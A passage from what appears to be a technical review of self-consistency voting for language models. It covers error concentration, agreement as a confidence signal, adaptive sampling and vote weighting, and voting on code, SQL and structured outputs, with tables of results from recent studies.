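Althoubi measured the effect with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples chosen at random give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

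Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

with the sum taken over all the wrong answers. If five wrong samples split four and one, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 1 if all five matched and 0 if they all differed. The table shows the average index with reasoning off and on. AMC is another school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options.

| Test | Qwen3 8B, off → on | Qwen3 32B, off → on |
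|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in every case. This may be because the model gets only the harder questions wrong when it reasons, and errors on those are more alike. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough questions to compare.

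Voting should be less useful when errors concentrate on the same wrong answer, but the overall effect was small because reasoning also prevents many errors. The concentration matters mainly on questions where fewer than half the samples are right, since otherwise the right answer almost always wins the vote. With reasoning on, the average share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

On MATH-500, voting among eight samples raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. Voting removed about 32% of the errors in the first case and 31% in the second. The accuracy gain was smaller with reasoning on because there were fewer errors to remove.

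The vote may have been less accurate with reasoning on for questions where only a minority of samples was right. With Qwen3 8B, it found the right answer on 6.7% of these questions with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. With Qwen3 32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Too few questions were in this group for the difference to be statistically significant.

Althoubi suggests that error concentration explains why Bahuguna's agreement gate failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode.

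### Why the type of question matters

Agreement worked much better as a confidence score on mathematics than on GPQA. In Althoubi's tests with the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.74 and 0.77 on GPQA.

Lucky guesses account for part of this difference. Suppose a model knows the answer to some multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. A confidence score may separate the known answers from the guesses, but it can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If the model's accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. The highest possible AUROC is then

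K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

The first term covers right answers that the model knew, and the second covers lucky guesses, which score higher than a wrong answer only half the time. Google's Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of its answers to GPQA, where a guess has a 25% chance of being right. This gives K = 0.18, so about 53% of its right answers were lucky, and no confidence score could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, only 0.13 below that limit.

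On a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, a guess is rarely right, so Ding and Bahuguna's GPQA results show agreement under unfavourable conditions.

### Unanimous wrong answers in medicine and finance

Samples can also agree on wrong answers to specialist questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a medical exam dataset. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

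They then tested each unanimous answer by searching a medical library for evidence against it, showing this evidence to the model and asking the question again. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. They combined this test with a check of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and used the result to decide which questions the program should answer. On MedQA, this cut the error rate by about a third, to 9.0%, but the program answered only about 55% of the unanimous questions.

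Zhang, Gondara and Novikova measured consistency by changing the question instead of repeating it. They reordered the options, reworded the question, translated it or added irrelevant text, among other changes. They counted an answer as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
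| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, and a company that accepted only consistent answers would cut its error rate by a third. It would still accept 60% of all the errors, because the models answered most questions consistently. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

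Independent samples can all give the same wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues used other runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. For five open-weight models, the simulated votes agreed about as much as the real ones, so a common wrong answer was enough to explain the consensus.

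With Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between runs could explain the rest. For example, one participant's prompt may have made a wrong answer more likely when another's did not.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If two models rarely make the same errors, agreement between them is stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement among one model's samples. Estimates of how often models share errors depend on how researchers count those errors.

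Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The questions were free-form, with many possible wrong answers, and the Llama model was much larger.

Ding found more overlap when looking only at GPQA questions that both models in a pair got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions, or 67%, compared with the 31% expected from their general preferences for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not significantly more than expected. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

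In the financial tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap would occur simply because the same questions are hard for both models.

Agreement between models is less reliable when they share errors. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they choose the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Both are then right on 70% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. This is still better than one model's 80%, but the error rate among agreed answers is about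 four times as high as in the first case.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) reports a test of 34 models on radiology questions. The models sometimes converged on a wrong answer, although correct majorities were usually larger than incorrect ones.

### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement between samples is more useful for deciding which answers to check than for deciding which to trust. In the financial tests, reviewing only the inconsistent answers, about 10% of the total, would have caught 40% of the errors. This is a good use of a limited number of human reviewers if it is acceptable to miss some errors.

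Before accepting high-agreement answers automatically, a developer can measure their error rate on questions with known answers. The sample has to be fairly large. If 300 randomly chosen high-agreement answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce an error-free sample of that size only about 5% of the time. With only 30 error-free answers, the rate could still be almost 10%. The test questions should resemble the real ones, because a threshold that works for school mathematics may fail on expert medical questions. Shuffling multiple-choice options between samples helps prevent a preference for one letter from looking like confidence.

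Agreement can also show when further samples are unlikely to change the vote. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Stopping early rarely adds errors even when the consensus is wrong, because the full vote would usually have returned the same wrong answer.

Using agreement to cut short a single chain of thought is less safe. Some programs interrupt the model several times to get its current answer, and stop the reasoning once these answers match. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which the matching answers were wrong. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 25% of them. In 57% it had not yet reached a conclusion, and the other 19% came from the format of the request. More reasoning might have corrected many of these answers.

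## Can the vote be made cheaper or more accurate?

A program can draw far fewer samples by stopping as soon as one answer is clearly ahead, usually with little loss of accuracy. Making the vote more accurate is harder. Reweighting the same samples has brought small gains at best. The methods that bring larger gains use something outside the vote, such as software tests, questions with known answers or a second model.

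### What extra samples cost and gain

Forty samples take about forty times as much computation as one, but the waiting time grows more slowly because a server can generate many samples at once. *ParaTempo* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured both with Qwen3.5 35B on one graphics processor, using three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. On average, a vote among 16 samples used 19 times as many tokens as a single answer but took less than three times as long. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 72.2%.

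The gain is much smaller on tests that models nearly solve. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Taking 15 samples used about 15 times as many tokens as taking one. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples, a net gain of one question.

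On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo concludes that extra samples add noise when a model is already reliable. But in these tests a second model read the samples and chose the answer, so accuracy might not fall if the answers were simply counted. Using 15 samples also removed four-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so its gain looks larger when measured by errors than by accuracy.

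Extra samples can raise accuracy more on harder problems. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) generated at least 80 answers per question with 11 open-weight models and used them to estimate how accurate a vote with unlimited samples would be. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right 76.3% of the time with one answer and 85.4% with a vote among five, and the estimated limit was 90.0%. Its accuracy kept rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four tests. About 80 samples were usually enough to come close to the limit.

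### When to stop sampling

Most questions don't need 80 samples. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) draws one sample at a time and stops when the leading answer is probably the model's most common one. The rule, as Feng and colleagues describe it, uses only n₁ and n₂, the numbers of votes for the two leading answers. It starts with every split of probability between those answers equally likely, then updates on the votes, which gives a Beta distribution.

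The confidence in the leader equals the chance of getting at most n₁ heads in n₁ + n₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. After three identical answers, this is the chance of at most three heads in four tosses, or 15/16 = 0.9375. The table uses a threshold of 0.95.

| Votes for the two leading answers | Confidence in the leader | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 4 and 0 | 0.969 | stop |
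| 4 and 1 | 0.891 | continue |
| 5 and 1 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 6 and 1 | 0.965 | stop |
| 8 and 2 | 0.967 | stop |

If the vote stays close, sampling stops at a set limit. According to Loo, the original paper reported up to 7.9 times fewer samples with an accuracy loss below 0.1%. The rule doesn't test whether the leading answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the first four samples will all agree on it in 66% of runs.

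Komiyama and colleagues use a related rule that compares the leading answer with all the others combined and reserves a little probability for answers that have not appeared yet. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples, and an average of about ten matched that of a fixed hundred. Token use fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because the questions on which sampling stops early often have short solutions.

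Other rules also use the model's confidence in each sample. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives confident samples more weight and stops after one sample if its confidence is high. With Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, this took about 70% less computation than a standard vote. In a second experiment, across three models and two mathematics tests, it took 18% to 41% less computation than the same method with equal weights, while accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.0 points.

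*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a rule that uses the model's probabilities for all the possible answers at the end of each chain of thought, not just the answer it picked. This may add little after long reasoning, because in Bahuguna's tests the model had already settled on one answer by that point.

### Fewer tokens can mean a longer wait

Early-stopping self-consistency draws samples in small batches and stops when all the samples in a batch give the same answer. It returns that answer, though Feng and colleagues point out that another answer may have more votes overall. The table compares it with other methods, using results from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues averaged over their four tests with Qwen3.5 35B.

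| Method | Accuracy | Waiting time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 65.3% | 87 s | 12,000 |
| Vote among 16 | 72.2% | 247 s | 225,000 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency, up to 16 | 70.7% | 300 s | 113,000 |
| ParaTempo, 16 at a time | 71.1% | 193 s | 157,000 |

Early stopping halved the number of tokens but lengthened the wait, because each batch could start only after the one before it had finished. A company that processes thousands of questions overnight would probably accept the delay, but a user waiting for one answer might not.

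ParaTempo, a method from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, starts all 16 chains together and extracts a provisional answer from each every 500 tokens. It ends chains whose answer has settled, drops those whose answer remains unsettled and uses the freed capacity to branch off from promising ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the average wait by 32% but also lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Some of the chains it ended might have reached the correct answer later.

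### Sharing a budget across questions

A program with many questions to answer can spend more of its samples on the uncertain ones. In Feng and colleagues' analysis, the value of another sample depends on the margin m = (√p₁ − √p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If the program knew every margin in advance, the best number of samples for a question would be

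ln(m/λ)/m if m is at least λ, and 0 otherwise,

where the cutoff λ depends on the total budget. With λ = 0.01, a question with a margin of 0.5 gets 8 samples, one with a margin of 0.1 gets 23 and one with a margin of 0.03 gets 37. A question with a margin below 0.01 gets none, because the same samples would do more good elsewhere. In their basic model of a test, halving the remaining error then takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many.

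In practice, the margins are unknown. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes programs that estimate the difficulty of each question first. Blend-ASC, a method from Feng and colleagues, instead ranks the questions after every sample by two measures of uncertainty and gives the next sample to the question with the lowest combined confidence. The first measure, the Beta rule, works well with few samples. The second is more cautious but has better theoretical guarantees with many samples, so its weight grows from 0 to 1 as the budget runs out. According to Feng and colleagues, the method needs no tuning and works with any budget.

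The next table shows how many samples per question each method needed to match a plain vote among 64 samples, averaged over six combinations of model and test.

| Method | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 64 | 64 |
| Allocation fixed in advance, margins known | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Adaptive-Consistency with a shared budget | 14.7 | 25.0 |
| Blend-ASC | 12.0 | 20.5 |

By this measure, Blend-ASC used 5.3 times fewer samples than a plain vote at the lower temperature and 3.1 times fewer at the higher one. The paper's headline figure for the lower temperature is 6.8 because it averages the savings of the six combinations, which gives more weight to the largest savings. Most of the benefit comes from adaptive sampling in general, since Blend-ASC needed only 18% fewer samples than the adapted version of Adaptive-Consistency.

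Feng and colleagues simulated these votes by drawing from 100 stored answers per question, and included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right. The savings therefore measure how quickly a method finds the answer that a very large vote would give. *PETS* (2026), which also allocates samples across questions, explicitly aims to find that answer and measures how often its result matches the vote with unlimited samples. Neither method can correct the answer when that vote is wrong.

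### Weighting votes by confidence

A majority vote counts every answer equally, however confident the model is in it. Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), a method from 2025, has the model estimate how likely each of its answers is to be true and gives more weight to answers with higher estimates. Each vote's weight is proportional to e^(c/T), where c is the model's confidence in the answer and T controls how much confidence matters.

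Suppose three samples give the answer 26 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give 18 with a confidence of 0.9 each. With T = 0.5, the total weights are 8.2 for 26 and 12.1 for 18, so 18 wins despite having fewer votes. With T = 1, the weights are 4.95 and 4.92, so 26 narrowly wins. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISC matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average.

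Althoubi found no such advantage when the number of samples was fixed at eight. The study compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote on eight open-weight models and five tests, for a total of 280 comparisons. Six methods each used a different signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words like "maybe", and the seventh combined all six. If weighting had no effect, about 14 of the 280 comparisons would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Only five did, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

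The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A signal's meaning could also change, as with Qwen3 8B, where a high probability for the answer's tokens pointed to a right answer when the reasoning mode was off and to a wrong one when it was on.

These results don't directly contradict the claim for CISC, which is about how many samples a program needs to reach a given accuracy. Each of Althoubi's tests also had only 83 to 500 questions, too few to detect a gain of less than a point. The average improvement was 0.6 points on the 90 AIME problems and 0.15 points on MATH-500.

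A much larger experiment did find a significant gain. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and divided each question's samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer, but the more its samples disagreed, the more of its vote it passed to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2% with Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, at a high temperature of 1.5.

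The baseline may have exaggerated the gain. It gave each of the 16 groups one vote, so a group split five to three counted as much as a unanimous one, and it counted ties as wrong. A direct count of all 128 answers would use some of the information this baseline discarded. Sakai and colleagues also tested the kind of confidence CISC uses, by asking the model whether its answers were true. For this model, that confidence was slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.47.

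Althoubi's test did not cover methods that discard samples instead of reweighting them. DeepConf, also from 2025, uses token probabilities to filter out weak chains of thought during or after generation. In tests by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, it used fewer than half as many tokens as a plain vote with Qwen3.5 but was less accurate on every test with both models. On AIME 2026, the more accurate of its two settings scored 68.3% with Qwen3.5, compared with 87.5% for the vote and 72.3% for a single sample. Scoring below a single sample suggests that the settings did not suit the method. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also developed a rival method, and they used at most 16 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each, so their results are weak evidence of how DeepConf performs with hundreds of samples.

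### Right answers that lose the vote

In an example from Marina and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is the author of Intensity?" 99 times. It gave the wrong answer, Stephen King, 47 times and the right one, Dean Koontz, 42 times, so a vote returns King.

An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any sample contains one. The oracle gap is how much more accurate it is than the vote. Komiyama and colleagues measured this gap on AIME 2025, using five answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B, and compared several real selectors.

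| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.0% |
| Plain vote | 85.4% |
| Language model as judge, in a tournament | 82.9% |
| Language model as judge, all answers together | 81.3% |
| Three reward models | 79.8% to 80.0% |
| Random choice | 76.3% |
| The model's own certainty | 75.8% |

The vote recovered 62% of the difference between a random choice and the oracle, more than any other method. Its lead over the reward models is clearer than its lead over the better judge, which is within the margin of error.

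On multiple-choice tests, the oracle's accuracy is an unrealistic target. If a model picks the right option 5% of the time, at least one of 50 samples will be right 92% of the time, even if the model is guessing. No selector can reliably pick out those lucky guesses.

### Tests, judges and rankers

Software tests can check a program directly. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, had models solve 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they took the published example tests, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write more, and chose the program that passed the most. A program may pass these tests and still fail the hidden ones that decide whether it is correct. Including the hidden tests when choosing among eight programs, in effect using an oracle, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 62.2%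 to 77.8%.

Most questions have no such test, but a reward model can choose among the answers instead. It is trained to score answers, often from people's preferences between pairs of them. More samples can make its choice worse, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer to get a high score. A vote doesn't have this weakness. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, attribute the problem partly to reward models that produce a score without any reasoning. They trained language models to reason before judging. This made a 32B model about 10% more accurate at judging a 1.7B model's answers, but barely improved a 1.7B judge.

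Marina and colleagues use a small program that learns from questions with known answers how to rank the candidates. It considers five features of each answer:

- its length
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any step in its reasoning strays from the rest
- how many intermediate steps its chains of thought share

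On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones, this ranker was more accurate with 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B than a plain vote was with 99. On MATH-500, it was only about as accurate as the other methods. A learned ranker may also lose its advantage on new kinds of questions. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on MATH-500, and on the four other tests it was no better than agreement alone at telling right answers from wrong ones.

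Combining different models can also make the vote more accurate. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B alone had an estimated limit of 90.0% and Nemotron Nano 9B had one of 73.0%, but together they reached 93.3%. The weaker model helped because it was right on some questions that the stronger one got wrong. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the gain over GPT-OSS-20B was one question. In a fairer test, Komiyama and colleagues chose each model's weight in the vote using AIME 2024, then applied those weights to AIME 2025. The combination matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 groups of three models.

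### Aggregators that read the reasoning

A trained aggregator reads the sampled chains of thought and writes a new solution, which may combine correct steps from several failed attempts. Unlike a vote, it can therefore return an answer that no sample contains. Aggarwal and colleagues train the sampling and aggregation stages together in ParaGator. Training rewards the sampling stage if at least one attempt is right, which encourages variety, and rewards the aggregation stage for a correct final answer.

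In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) briefly train a small add-on to the model on eight attempts at a question, then have the adjusted model solve the question again. They evaluated this method on ten mathematics and science tests, using sets of eight attempts in which few or none were right. The table shows average accuracy with Qwen3 4B.

| Method | No attempt right | At most three of eight right |
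|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 0% | 22.7% |
| Model reads all eight attempts in its prompt | 19.6% | 35.0% |
| Model trains briefly on the attempts | 40.8% | 57.6% |
| Model ignores the attempts and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens | 46.7% | 46.7% |

In the first column, the aggregators may have solved many of the questions again rather than recovered the right answers from failed attempts, because the same model did better when it reasoned at length without using those attempts. The attempts clearly helped only when some were right. Even then, the model that read them in its prompt scored below the single long chain, so misleading attempts can lower accuracy more than correct ones raise it.

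These sets were deliberately unfavourable to voting. The aggregator also learned from solutions written by much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those solutions alone don't explain its results, because an ordinary aggregator trained on them did much worse.

### Several samples or one longer chain?

Instead of generating several independent samples, a model could use the same computation to reason for longer or revise its own answer. Gu and colleagues compared independent samples with repeated attempts in which the model had access to its earlier answers. With the same number of solutions, independent samples did better on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

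Of the three explanations they tested for the difference, a lack of exploration seemed to be the main cause. After seeing an earlier answer, the models reasoned much less and often repeated it. In one example, Qwen3 14B gave 147 as both its seventh and its eighth answer to a problem whose correct answer was 735, with almost the same reasoning. Voting did not explain the difference, which remained when they also held a vote among the repeated attempts. Longer prompts did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged.

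The repeated attempts in this comparison used fewer tokens, so the two approaches did not get equal computation. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sharma and Chopra that did match the computation and found the opposite, with a weighted vote among successive revisions beating a plain vote among independent samples. The two studies also combined the answers differently, so we can't tell from them which approach is better for the same amount of computation.

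For a model that has answered with little or no reasoning, longer reasoning may be a better first step than voting. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, one sample from Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode was more accurate than a vote among eight samples without it, although this comparison did not match token counts either. But Althoubi also cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its normal stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

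Separate samples are also faster than one long chain. A model writes a chain one token at a time, so a chain 16 times as long takes at least 16 times as long. In the experiments by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 16 separate chains took less than three times as long as one.

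## How are long or structured outputs put to a vote?

A program can only count votes if it can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for whole numbers. But two summaries, two programs or two JSON records with 20 fields rarely match character for character, even when both are right. If the vote requires an exact match, every sample may get only one vote.

### Comparing answers in words

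For short answers, a program usually extracts the final answer from each output, rewrites it in a standard form and compares the results. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) gives symbolic form as an example, which lets 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. The rewriting rules have to suit the task, since ignoring capital letters correctly matches "Paris" with "paris" but also matches Co (cobalt) with CO (carbon monoxide).

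A language model can compare longer answers. Semantic entropy uses one to group answers by meaning. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all the samples into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent response. The table shows results with eight samples. BIRD-SQL tests how well a model writes database queries, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

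| Test and model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| BIRD-SQL, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.4% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | not applicable | 67.7% |

On BIRD-SQL, the model only read the queries, yet it did almost as well as the ordinary vote, which ran them and compared their results. However, language models count imperfectly and can lose track of information in long prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from eight to 16.

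Consistency may also be the wrong criterion for some tasks. When PaLM 2-L summarised government reports, choosing the most consistent summary raised the score for word overlap with an expert's summary from 38.8 to 40.2, while choosing the most detailed one raised it to 42.4.

Researchers still use both kinds of comparison. The baselines in *PoTRE* (2026) compare structured answers by exact match, but use a model to find the consensus among free-form answers about finance.

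### Choosing the most typical output

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of similarity. It chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to the others. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the rule as

ŷ = argmax over y′ in H of Σ G(y, y′), summed over all y in E.

Here H is the set of candidates, E is the set of samples used for comparison, and G measures how similar two outputs are. H and E are often the same samples.

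Suppose a model has to name three countries that border Argentina, and G counts the countries two lists have in common.

| Sample | Answer | Shared with the other two lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chile, Bolivia, Brazil | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 2 | Chile, Bolivia, Peru | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | Chile, Brazil, Ecuador | 2 + 1 = 3 |

No two lists match, so an ordinary vote ends in a tie. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the first list, the only one that is entirely correct. If G is instead 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of votes, so self-consistency is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding.

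The choice of G matters because its faults carry over to the chosen outputs. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies of machine translation in which using BLEU as G favoured shorter sentences, and using COMET led to more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them.

### Running programs and queries

Two database queries can look quite different and return the same rows. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a vote that compares the rows:

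1. Sample 16 solutions at a temperature of 1.2 and extract the query from each.
2. Run the queries, and discard any that fail or return nothing.
3. Group the queries that return identical results.
4. Return a query from the largest group.

This can go wrong in two ways. An empty result is sometimes the right answer, such as when a user asks for overdue invoices and there are none. Different queries can also return the same rows by coincidence. A search for people over 18 and one for people aged 18 or over give the same result if the database contains no 18-year-olds. *Query and Conquer* (2025) applies minimum Bayes risk decoding to the results instead, so queries whose results partly overlap can raise each other's scores.

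Voting on programs by their outputs also requires test inputs, and poor inputs can make the vote much less accurate. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) sampled 50 programs per problem from three Gemini models and had the model write test inputs. One common voting rule discards every program that raises an error on any input, then groups the rest by their outputs. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, this rule scored between 43.9% and 77.4%, while taking the first program with valid syntax scored between 90.9% and 97.0%.

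The rule did badly because some inputs fell outside what the problem asked for, and even correct programs failed on them. When Jiang and colleagues kept the failing programs and counted an error as another kind of output, the vote scored between 92.1% and 98.8%. It still helped little where the models were already strong. On MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, it beat the first valid program in only two of nine settings and did worse in five.

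Accuracy depended more on the quality of the inputs than on how agreement was counted. Better inputs raised accuracy by up to 11.3 points, while three ways of counting agreement differed by at most 1.4 points on the same inputs. The best inputs came from first asking the model for kinds of input, such as "an empty list", and then for examples of each.

Voting helps more on harder problems. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives programs partial credit when their outputs agree on only some inputs. A program's score is the number of times its output matches another program's, summed over all inputs. With 64 samples from Qwen3 4B on LiveCodeBench, this raised accuracy from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one sample was correct on 48.9% of the problems. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's test inputs but not its expected outputs, so the gain might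 be smaller with inputs written by a model.

### Whole records or separate fields

A JSON record can go to a vote as a whole or one field at a time. Suppose a model has to extract the city and country of a company's head office, and four samples give these records.

| Sample | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | France |
| 2 | Paris | US |
| 3 | London | UK |
| 4 | Manchester | UK |

A vote on whole records ties because each of the four records gets one vote. A vote on each field selects Paris and UK, with two of the four votes each. No sample contained that combination, yet it is valid under any schema that accepts each value separately.

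Minimum Bayes risk decoding shows where the combination comes from. Let G count matching fields, and compare each sample with itself as well as with the others. Every sampled record then scores 3, because it matches itself in two fields and one other record in one field. A record with Paris and UK matches one field in each of the four samples, so it scores 4. The samples tie if the program must choose among them, but it chooses Paris and UK if it can build any record.

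Building a new record can still be the better option. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) reports that computing the best structured answer directly does better than choosing among the samples. The advantage can be large for records with many fields. Suppose a record has 20 fields, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then only 12% of samples are right in every field. With five samples, a vote on whole records returns a fully correct one about 19% of the time, assuming that no two wrong records match and ties are broken at random. A vote on each field gets all 20 right at least 84% of the time.

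This calculation assumes that the fields are independent, but city and country are not. A program can vote on the pair instead. It can also choose the city first, then count countries only among the samples that gave that city. In the example, this leaves a tie between France and the US, but either result is a record that the model generated. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a majority vote for diagrams, where the parts also have to satisfy constraints together.

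Voting can also work on parts of a table or text. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) compares query results cell by cell, because two whole results would count as different even if only their column order differed. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) samples several corrections of a text and keeps only the edits that recur. A missing article has few possible corrections, so the same edit should appear often, whereas style rewrites vary more.

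### Constraints keep samples usable

Self-consistency needs varied samples, but raising the temperature can also break their format. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, measured an extreme case in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Tokens that are acceptable separately can then form invalid text. For example, a decimal point can come first in ".1" or second in "1.", but a model that fills both positions at once may write "..". Their method accounts for all the positions together and added about 4% to the running time.

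The table shows accuracy on function calls in JSON, with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1.

| Model | Greedy, free | Greedy, constrained | Sampled, free | Sampled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 59.6% | 65.6% | 56.6% | 63.3% |

Sampling reduced Dream-7B's share of valid outputs from 86.7% to 31.2%, which explains most of its drop in accuracy. LLaDA-8B lost little, so not all such models have this problem.

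Dang and Ermon did not hold a vote, but their figures for Dream-7B indicate that a constraint would mainly reduce the number of samples needed for one. Without the constraint, a program would need about three samples for each usable vote. The usable samples were right 71% of the time (22.3/31.2), about as often as the constrained samples, although more of them probably came from easy requests.

### When the constraint changes the winner

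Discarding invalid samples and masking invalid tokens can produce different winners. In the earlier PyTorch example, masking made the wrong function the most likely choice, so a vote over many masked samples would return it. A vote that discards invalid samples would favour the correct function, which the model generates far more often than the wrong one without masking.

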